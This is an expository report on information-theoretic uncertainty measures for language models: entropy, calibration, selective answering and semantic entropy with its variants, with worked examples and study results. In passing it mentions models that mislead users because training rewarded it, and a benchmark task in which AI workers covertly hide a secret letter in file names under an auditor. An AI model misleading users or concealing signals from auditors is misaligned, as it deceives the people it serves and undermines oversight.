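# Information-theoretic uncertainty quantification for language model reliability

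## What entropy measures and what a reliability score is for

Uncertainty quantification for language models is the attempt to give each answer a number for how likely it is to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give an example from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024. They asked it for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably not a real person. The model named *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, but an internet search turned up no such book. When they asked how confident it was, the model apologized and named *The Jewish Cookbook*, which is by Leah Koenig, in a reply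 that, like the first, had nothing in its wording to warn a reader.

If each answer came with a usable reliability score, a program could withhold doubtful answers, look up the facts, or pass the question to a person. Much of the research bases this score on information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, and especially on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Probabilities are a natural starting point because a language model computes them before it produces each word.

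### From token probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the token that marks the end. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same question should get the same answer every time. The program can also pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

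A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model's next token is drawn. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At temperature 1, these stay the same. At temperature 0.5, they are squared and rescaled to add up to one, which gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At temperature 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives a flatter distribution of 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Any measure based on sampled answers therefore depends on the temperature. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) tested OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that temperature noticeably changed how well every sampling-based measure it tried could predict errors.

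The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose these products are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "London" when the question is "What is the capital of France?" Two independent draws then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, so asking twice produces different answers 58% of the time. The model doesn't change between draws. Both answers come from the same distribution, and information theory offers several ways to describe its shape.

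### Entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. A certain outcome carries no surprise, an outcome with probability 0.5 carries 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 carries 2.30. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

For the three capitals above, the entropy is 0.94 nats. It would be zero if one answer had all the probability. The maximum for three outcomes is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which it would reach if all three were equally likely.

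Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. It is the average surprise of someone who expects q while the outcomes in fact follow p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" The paper estimated the true answer distribution from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. The estimate was 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, which has an entropy of 0.63 nats. If a model gives Elsa 0.9 and Anna 0.1, its cross-entropy is 0.67 × 0.105 + 0.33 × 2.303, or 0.83 nats.

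The model's expectations have therefore cost 0.20 nats more than the true ones would have. This excess is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler, in full):

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) puts it in terms of data compression, as the average extra length of a message when the code suits q and the data follow p. Since −ln q(y) equals −ln p(y) plus ln [p(y)/q(y)], averaging over p gives an identity that most of the field leans on:

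cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

or, for the princesses, 0.83 = 0.63 + 0.20.

Language models learn to predict text by minimizing this cross-entropy on each token, so the identity also splits their training loss. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate that the part no model could remove is about 0.32 nats per byte of recent web text, within a range of 0.26 to 0.33. Any loss above that floor is KL divergence from the true next-token distribution.

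Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces the entropy of another, on average. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question and another gives it 0.1. If either model is equally likely to be answering, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 and the answer's entropy is 0.693 nats. Knowing which model is answering reduces the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information between the model's identity and the answer is 0.368 nats. This also equals the average KL divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, so it measures how much the models disagree. Two models that both gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 would have the same average prediction but zero mutual information.

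### Two kinds of uncertainty

Tomov and colleagues interpret the identity as splitting total uncertainty, the cross-entropy, into two parts. The entropy of the true answer distribution is aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question because several answers are right or the outcome is random. The KL divergence is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and better training could remove it.

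One of their medical examples, "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", has one correct answer, insulin, so the aleatoric term is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. The epistemic term equals −ln q(insulin), which is 0.11 nats for a model that gives insulin a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 nats for one that gives it 0.1. Another example, "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. Their likelihoods differ, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. An underspecified question is a separate case because it has several readings, and asking the user which one they meant would remove the spread.

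Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with simple examples. Tomorrow's temperature is uncertain for any forecaster, whereas the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 is always 5, so GPT-4o mini's answer of 6 reflects only a lack of knowledge.

The weather example also shows that the line between chance and missing information can move. Adding this morning's satellite images to a model's inputs would reduce its uncertainty, and some of what had looked like chance would now count as missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention. The same variability can fall on either side, depending on the class of models and the inputs considered.

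The identity is also hard to apply in practice because it needs the true distribution p, and a deployed system has only its own q. The entropy of q is neither of the identity's two terms. In the *Frozen* example, the less accurate model, which assigns Elsa a probability of 0.9, has an entropy of 0.33 nats, while a model that matched p exactly would have a higher entropy of 0.63 nats.

### Why the entropy of wordings misleads

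Even on questions with a single answer, entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. Kuhn and colleagues change the capital-city example so that the three probabilities belong to "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, the same as when the answers were Paris, Rome and London, although the model now gives nine-tenths of its probability to one city. Adding the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats. This entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. (The published table gives 0.31 and 0.16 because it divides each sum by the number of outcomes.)

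An answer's probability also falls with its length, because each further token multiplies it by a number below one. If each token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81, a ten-token answer 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Surprise adds up across tokens, reaching 1.05 nats for the ten-token answer and 2.11 nats for the twenty-token answer. A model that answers in a full sentence will therefore look less certain than one that answers in a word, regardless of what either has learned about the subject.

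A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes longer answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is roughly true in some cases but not others. The geometric mean can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Take a ten-token sentence in which nine tokens have probability 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.3. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.27, but the geometric mean is 0.88. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a related problem in which an early token is wrong and every later token is highly probable given the mistake.

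### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers use at least four standards to judge a score, whether it is an entropy or something else. An operator can do progressively more with a score that meets the later standards.

The most common metric for evaluating reliability scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten does not change it. An operator therefore cannot tell from a high AUROC whether a risk score of 0.2 is low.

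Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated probability can be used directly to make decisions. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining to answer, answering is better whenever the chance of error is below 10%.

But a predictor can be calibrated and nearly useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention one that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with artificial cases whose exact probabilities are known. In one set, half of the AI workers have hidden a secret letter in a file name, and an auditor judges how likely it is that a given worker did. In the easiest version, the auditor knows which letter is secret. The probability of hiding is 26/27 if that letter is in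 the relevant place and zero if it is not. A predictor that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated here. Yet it misses almost everything there is to learn, because its KL divergence from the exact probabilities equals the mutual information between case and outcome, which is 0.61 nats out of a possible 0.69 by the benchmark's formulas.

On the same benchmark, the most accurate model varied by task. With 25 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest of sixteen models to the exact probabilities for peer-review decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for the hidden letters and company defaults. More examples did not always help. On peer review, going from no examples to fifty raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence from the exact probabilities from 0.199 to 0.411 nats, but lowered it from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to output probabilities.

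On real questions nobody has exact probabilities, only answers that turn out right or wrong, so evaluators group answers of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is right. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result is sensitive to how the groups are drawn. A model can also be calibrated on tokens without being calibrated on facts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating 45 public model checkpoints improved their next-token loss by less than 0.34%, so their next-token probabilities needed little correction. But a model that is calibrated on which token comes next in a text should give a mistake a high probability if many web pages repeat it.

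### Ten answers and two scores

In selective answering, a system answers only when the risk score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines the two main measures of such a system, which are the share of questions it answers and the error rate among those answers. This report calls the first measure the answer rate. Many papers call it coverage, which has another meaning in conformal prediction. Changing the threshold trades the answer rate against the error rate, and plotting the two rates across thresholds gives a curve.

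The table compares two risk scores on the same ten hypothetical answers, five right and five wrong. Each row loosens the threshold just enough to accept one more answer.

| Answer rate | Score A admits | Error rate, A | Score B admits | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no. 1, right (0.03) | 0% | no. 1, right (0.02) | 0% |
| 20% | no. 2, wrong (0.05) | 50% | no. 3, right (0.06) | 0% |
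| 30% | no. 3, right (0.12) | 33% | no. 4, right (0.09) | 0% |
| 40% | no. 4, right (0.18) | 25% | no. 5, right (0.15) | 0% |
| 50% | no. 5, right (0.25) | 20% | no. 7, wrong (0.40) | 20% |
| 60% | no. 6, right (0.33) | 17% | no. 8, wrong (0.45) | 33% |
| 70% | no. 7, wrong (0.55) | 29% | no. 9, wrong (0.52) | 43% |
| 80% | no. 8, wrong (0.68) | 38% | no. 10, wrong (0.60) | 50% |
| 90% | no. 9, wrong (0.80) | 44% | no. 6, right (0.71) | 44% |
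| 100% | no. 10, wrong (0.92) | 50% | no. 2, wrong (0.90) | 50% |

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 25 pairs. Score A ranks the wrong answer higher in 21 of them. Four of the wrong answers outrank all five right ones, and the fifth, answer 2, outranks only answer 1. Score A's AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84. Score B also ranks 21 pairs correctly. It misranks the other four because it rates answer 6, a right answer, as riskier than four of the wrong ones. The two scores have the same AUROC, and 0.84 is a respectable figure.

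The two scores differ greatly for a cautious operator who sets a threshold strict enough to let through only two answers in ten. Score A then has an error rate of 50%, no better than answering everything, while score B has no errors. Score A gives one wrong answer a very low risk score, which has little effect across 25 pairs but makes half of the two answers that reach the user wrong.

One way to compare reliability scores is to set the highest error rate an operator can tolerate, then measure the largest share of questions the model can answer with each score without exceeding it. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this share alongside AUROC, with an error limit of 20%. Which score is better can depend on the limit. In the table, at a 20% limit, the model can answer 60% of the questions using score A and 50% using score B.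 At a 10% limit, it can answer only 10% using score A and 40% using score B.

Researchers often want a single number anyway, so they use the area under the whole curve of error rate against answer rate. This area is 0.31 for score A and 0.24 for score B (lower is better), but it averages over thresholds an operator may never use. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the error rate among answers is unsuitable for this kind of averaging. Subtracting the area of a perfect ranking does not fully fix the problem, because the result still depends on the model's overall accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) similarly criticizes AUROC for including score ranges where no deployed system operates, and adds a measure confined to the most uncertain outputs.

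*SpanUQ* (2026) scores the uncertainty of short spans within longer answers and checks them against human judgments. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% of spans lowered the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%, a large reduction that still left about one in ten wrong.

### From a measured error rate to a guaranteed one

An error rate measured on past questions is only an estimate of the rate on future ones. All four answers that score B let through were correct, but if the true error rate for such answers were 30%, four correct answers in a row would still occur about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Larger samples reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it, and choosing the threshold that performed best on the sample makes the estimated error rate too low. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by tuning the threshold to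 a target error rate, measuring the actual rate on new questions and reporting the difference.

A guarantee goes further and bounds the error in advance. It needs a calibration set (labelled examples held back for choosing the threshold) and a rule backed by a theorem. Conformal prediction is the best-known source of such rules. The guarantee also assumes that new questions are of the same kind as the calibration examples. Most scores for language models have no such guarantee. Gillis and Trappenberg class semantic entropy, consistency checks and stated confidence as heuristics, because researchers validate them by their correlation with errors and none has a guarantee that would still hold if the model, prompt or subject changed.

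## The view that disagreement among sampled answers reveals errors

A score can rank answers usefully without a guarantee, and the best-known such score comes from asking a model the same question several times. If a question has one right answer and the model gives several incompatible ones, at most one of them can be correct. Kuhn and colleagues based semantic entropy on this observation in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised the method and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), and later work often uses the revised method as the baseline for comparison.

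### Why answers would scatter

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names KRAS G12C, the mutated protein that the drug blocks, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation.

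On this view, a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one meaning, even if it can word that meaning in many ways. A model that has not learned the fact spreads its probability over several plausible answers, so its sampled answers may differ in meaning. Such disagreement is therefore a sign that the model has not learned the fact, and an outside program can measure it without access to the correct answer.

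Farquhar and colleagues consider it very important that semantic entropy doesn't require labelled mistakes. A detector trained on labelled mistakes relies on future mistakes resembling them, and it requires people who can recognize mistakes. Semantic entropy has neither requirement, so a developer can apply it to a new subject immediately.

The claim does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, which need not cause its sampled answers to disagree. A model may repeat a misconception from its training data, reason badly in a systematic way, or mislead users because training rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues think these errors have different causes than inconsistent ones and need separate remedies.

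### The algorithm, step by step

The procedure has three stages: sampling, grouping and computing the entropy. Ten invented answers to the sotorasib question will serve as an example.

Farquhar and colleagues sample answers at temperature 1, drawing each token from the fifty most probable, narrowed to the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and test how well the score predicts whether that answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues had found the highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, a compromise between varied answers and accurate ones, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling made little difference.

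The second stage groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. The test has to run in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one. For example, "KRAS G12C" implies "a form of KRAS", but the reverse does not hold. The test also has to include the question, since "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself. A second language model checks for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose to prompt GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

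The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of each existing group until it finds a match. The answer joins the matching group, or starts a new one if nothing matches. Suppose five of the ten answers mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and two mean EGFR, another protein. Comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons, but this procedure takes only 14 if the groups open in order of size, largest first.

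In the simplest version of the third stage, the probability of each meaning is its share of the samples, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

The score would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten had different meanings. It applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it would be 1.03 whichever of the three proteins the user saw.

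Farquhar and colleagues call this count-based version discrete semantic entropy. Their main version also uses token probabilities. It takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer, adds up these means within each group, and rescales the totals into probabilities that sum to one. If the means were 0.9 for each G12C answer, 0.7 for each G12D answer and 0.5 for each EGFR answer, the totals would be 4.5, 2.1 and 1.0. Rescaling gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, with an entropy of 0.93 nats.

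The 2023 formula instead averaged the surprise of the observed meanings with equal weight, however rare each one was. It gives 1.17 nats for shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1.20 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so a question on which nine answers in ten agreed would look slightly riskier than one with a three-way split. Weighting each meaning by its probability gives 1.03 and 0.33 nats, which puts the two questions in the expected order. OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that the new formula worked much better in a blog post that shares the *Nature* paper's title, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

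The method requires judgement mainly in grouping the answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the entailment check 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. The check's mistakes can raise or lower the score. LLaMA 2 70B sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged the question, although the answers do not conflict. OATML found the opposite mistake, in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

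### What the 2024 study measured

For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. Some datasets provide supporting passages, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. They sampled ten answers per question and used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's best attempt matched the reference answer.

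They compared semantic entropy with three other scores. The first was the entropy of wordings, adjusted for length. The second, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "true" when it was shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main answer was true. The prompt included up to twenty solved examples. The third, embedding regression, was a probe (a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input) trained on questions with known answers.

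| Score | Average AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The average score for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The count-based version did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. Embedding regression did even worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

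Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large part of these models' mistakes, because semantic entropy, which can detect only confabulations, outperformed the probe, which could in principle detect every kind of error. This inference depends on the probe being a good detector. The probe was a simple logistic regression on the last layer's activations, trained on only 400 questions per dataset, and a weak probe would do worse than semantic entropy even if consistent errors were common.

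The figure of 0.79 also depends on the set-up. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested many of the same models on the same five datasets, again with ten samples. For LLaMA 2 70B, the average AUROC was 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True), which reverses the earlier order. They grouped answers with DeBERTa instead of GPT-3.5 and judged correctness with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of GPT-4. Either change could have affected the result. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size and might become more competitive.

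*BEACON* (2026) reports a much lower figure for semantic entropy alone, an AUROC of 0.595 on its benchmark, which is not far above chance. The best variant of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier family of methods that compares sampled answers with one another, reached 0.579. A detector that combined semantic entropy with thirty other features reached 0.825 in its best run. The other features include how stable the answer is when the question is paraphrased and how consistent the model's written reasoning is.

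### Meanings that never appeared

Ten samples may miss some of the meanings a model could produce, which biases the count-based entropy estimate downwards. If a model gives one meaning with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the true entropy is 0.50 nats. Two sampled answers agree 68% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and differ 32% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.69 nats. The average estimate is 0.22 nats, less than half the true value. More samples shrink the gap, but slowly when a model has many rare answers.

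McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a survey has missed. The clue is the number of species seen exactly once. If many turned up only once, others probably escaped notice altogether. Applied to answers, with k observed meanings, n samples and f₁ meanings seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

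S = kn / (n − f₁)

The alphabet in the title is the set of possible meanings, and S is its estimated size. If ten answers split 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 among five meanings, then k is 5 and f₁, the number of meanings seen only once, is 3. The formula gives 7.1 meanings, so about two have not yet appeared. The 5–3–2 split has no meaning seen only once, so the estimate stays at three.

The estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because its denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues combine it with an earlier measure that treats the answers as points in a network, joined by links whose strength is the probability of entailment. This measure can give a fractional number of groups, so two separate clusters count as two, but two partly linked clusters count as between one and two. The combined estimate is the larger of the two numbers, or the network measure alone when every answer is different.

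The correction then changes the entropy formula in two places. It multiplies each observed share p by k/S, which sets some probability aside for unseen meanings. Calling the reduced share q, it divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that probability would turn up at all in n samples:

H = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), with q = pk/S

The division gives extra weight to rare meanings, because each one that appeared represents others that did not. With the Good–Turing estimate alone, the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.81 nats for the 5–2–1–1–1 split, but only from 1.03 to 1.08 nats for the 5–3–2 split.

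McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they compared the ten-sample estimates with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples. The corrected estimate was closest for every model on all four datasets. For Mistral 7B on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the mean squared error fell from 1.37 to 0.68. The typical error was therefore still about 0.8 nats, which is large compared with the scores in the examples above.

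A better estimate of entropy also detected errors better. In a ranking of eleven scores by AUROC, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, and both standard versions of semantic entropy fell between seventh and eleventh. But two estimates of the number of meanings, which involve no entropy calculation, ranked at least as high as the corrected entropy. Results from Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 had already suggested that counting meanings could detect errors. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, ten answers contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got a trivia question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, counting was much weaker, at 0.66 against 0.77.

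In the same ranking, the entropy of wordings, which semantic entropy was meant to replace, came third or fourth, ahead of both standard versions of semantic entropy. In the *Nature* study, it had trailed semantic entropy by ten points. The two studies used different models, datasets and judges, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differ, but they make it hard to say that grouping answers by meaning always helps.

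The correction can greatly overestimate the probability of rare meanings. This happened on three questions where a very rare meaning appeared by chance among the first ten answers of Gemma 3 12B, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference. The correction also assumes that the answers are grouped correctly by meaning. If the entailment check splits one meaning into several, the uncorrected estimate may already be too high, and the correction raises it further. On questions where a human annotator saw more than one meaning among the answers of GPT-4o mini, the check agreed with the annotator on about 85% of pairs.

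### Letting the question set the number of samples

Ten samples are more than an easy question needs but may be too few for a hard one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a method that varies the number. The method assigns a probability to each possible distribution over meanings and updates these probabilities after every sample. It reports the average entropy, weighted by these probabilities, and stops sampling once the variance of the entropy falls below a chosen threshold.

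The difference from counting is clearest when all the answers agree. Suppose there are two possible meanings and, before sampling, every split of probability between them is equally likely. The average entropy is 0.46 nats after two matching answers and 0.25 nats after ten. Counting gives zero in both cases, even though ten matching answers are stronger evidence than two.

Token probabilities narrow the range further. If a model has produced two different sentences that both mean Paris, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the method can rule out every distribution that gives Paris a probability below 0.8. The method can therefore work with a single sample. If one answer has probability 0.97, all other answers together have only 0.03, so the entropy must be low.

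The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice. To estimate how it varies, Ciosek and colleagues sampled a hundred answers to each of 200 other questions per dataset. These answers need no correctness labels, but generating them takes extra computation.

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B (January 2025). Their method's gain over counting was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, their method had an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for counting, and 0.763 with five, against 0.734. For Mistral Small on the same dataset, five samples gave 0.691 against 0.688, a difference within the margin of error. On average across their tests, their method needed 53% as many samples as the *Nature* method to reach the same AUROC.

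*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this framework but changes how the answers are sampled. Ordinary sampling often produces answers with the same meaning. This method deletes each token of an answer in turn and measures how much the meaning shifts, which identifies the tokens that matter most. It then replaces an important token with another probable one and lets the model continue from there. In "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", the final letter matters more than the verb, so the method might change C to D.

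An answer steered in this way is not a fair sample from the model, so the method weights it by the probability the model gave the substituted token. If D had a probability of 0.3, the new answer would count as 0.3 of a sample. The method also drops the separate set of questions that Ciosek and colleagues used. It estimates the number of meanings from the first few answers, assuming that surprising tokens at important positions suggest more alternatives.

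Sun and colleagues report that, on four question-answering datasets, their method detected errors about as well as existing methods with about half as many samples when few samples were allowed. With equal numbers of samples, it improved AUROC by 12.6% on average. The method needs token probabilities and the ability to restart a model from an edited answer, which not every commercial service offers.

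Both adaptive methods save the most on questions where the first answers are highly probable and agree. These include most of the questions a model reliably answers correctly, but also any on which it is consistently wrong.

### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

An answer is either in a group or outside it, so grouping treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" from the BSkyB example as no more alike than "1998" and "2005". Better counting does not address this weakness. Nikitin and colleagues' kernel language entropy replaces the groups with a table of similarities between every pair of answers.

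The calculation needs a generalization of entropy called von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems. The table of similarities is a matrix K, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. Its eigenvalues λ are then non-negative numbers that also add up to one, and they take the place of the probabilities:

entropy = −Σ λ ln λ

Suppose half of the answers give the year and the other half give the full date. Hard grouping produces two groups of 0.5 each and an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the two have similarity s, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. When s is 0.8, these are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. The entropy is zero when s is 1 and 0.69 nats when s is 0. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, some choice of K reproduces semantic entropy exactly, so semantic entropy is a special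 case of their score.

In their best version, the similarities come from the entailment classifier, which compares each pair of answers in both directions and scores each direction 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between those answers in a network. The similarity between two answers is then the amount of heat that would reach one if heat were placed on the other and spread along the links for a fixed time. This time has to be chosen, but the researchers found that a default value worked about as well as one tuned on 100 examples per dataset.

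Across sixty combinations of model and dataset, kernel language entropy won significantly more often than semantic entropy. For LLaMA 2 70B, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.14 higher on all five datasets, including a rise from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia questions. The change a user would notice on those questions was smaller, with accuracy, averaged over all possible answer rates, rising from 0.79 to 0.82. Its lead over P(True) was 0.02 or less on four of the five datasets, with error margins of about 0.03. For Falcon 40B on Google search questions, kernel language entropy scored slightly below semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues, working with newer and smaller models, ranked kernel language entropy among their top three methods.

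Similarity between answers can also hide disagreement. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are closely related proteins, but they are incompatible answers to the sotorasib question. If the classifier labels such a pair neutral instead of contradictory, the link between them lowers the entropy and makes the model's answers look more reliable than they are.

SeSE, a method from 2026, also replaces hard groups with a network of similar answers. It measures the network's structural entropy, which depends on how neatly the network divides into nested groups.

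### Scores from a single answer

All these methods need several sampled answers to each new question. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, need them only during training. A developer samples many answers to each training question, computes the question's semantic entropy and labels it high or low. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the model's internal activations. For a new question, the classifier needs only one pass through the model.

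These probes can be trained without correct answers, unlike the embedding regression in the *Nature* study. But they learn to imitate semantic entropy, so they also learn from its grouping errors, and nothing in their training teaches them to flag errors the model makes consistently. They also require access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial systems don't have. Sun and colleagues describe single-sample methods in general as efficient but limited in accuracy.

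The probability of a single answer generated at low temperature takes even less compute to obtain. Ciosek and colleagues tested this score too. For Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, its AUROC was only 0.594, well below the 0.734 achieved by simple counting over five samples. For Mistral Small 24B, the two methods were much closer, at 0.672 and 0.688, so generating four more answers and running the entailment checks added less than two points of AUROC. The gap for Mistral was wider on Google search questions, at 0.695 against 0.762.

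Token clustering is meant to remove differences of wording within a single pass. At each step a model assigns probabilities to many candidate tokens, some of which are near-synonyms. If the candidates are "America" at 0.5, "USA" at 0.3 and "Canada" at 0.2, their entropy is 1.03 nats. Merging the first two lowers it to 0.50. This requires token probabilities but no further answers. It can merge only alternatives at the same position, so it cannot match two sentences that make the same point in a different order. A first token such as "The" or "In" also gives little information about what the rest of the sentence will mean.

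### What the methods cost

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. The group considers about five samples enough, and the rest of the computation goes to checking which samples have the same meaning. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples, but it stays manageable when the samples fall into only a few distinct meanings. Kuhn and colleagues note that one comparison with DeBERTa, a small classifier, is faster than generating a single token with a large model.

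| Method | Full answers per question | Access to the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from counts | 5 to 10 | Answers only | Entailment checks against each group |
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | 5 to 10 | Token probabilities | The same |
| Correction for unseen meanings | 10 in the main tests | Answers only | Entailment checks on all pairs |
| Adaptive Bayesian sampling | Varies, about half as many on average | Token probabilities; for steered samples, restarting from an edited answer | Numerical integration; for steered samples, a similarity check for each token |
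| Kernel language entropy | 10 in the tests | Answers only | Entailment checks on all pairs, then a small matrix calculation |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | Internal activations | Repeated sampling once, to create training labels |
| Token clustering | 1 | Token probabilities | Grouping candidate tokens |

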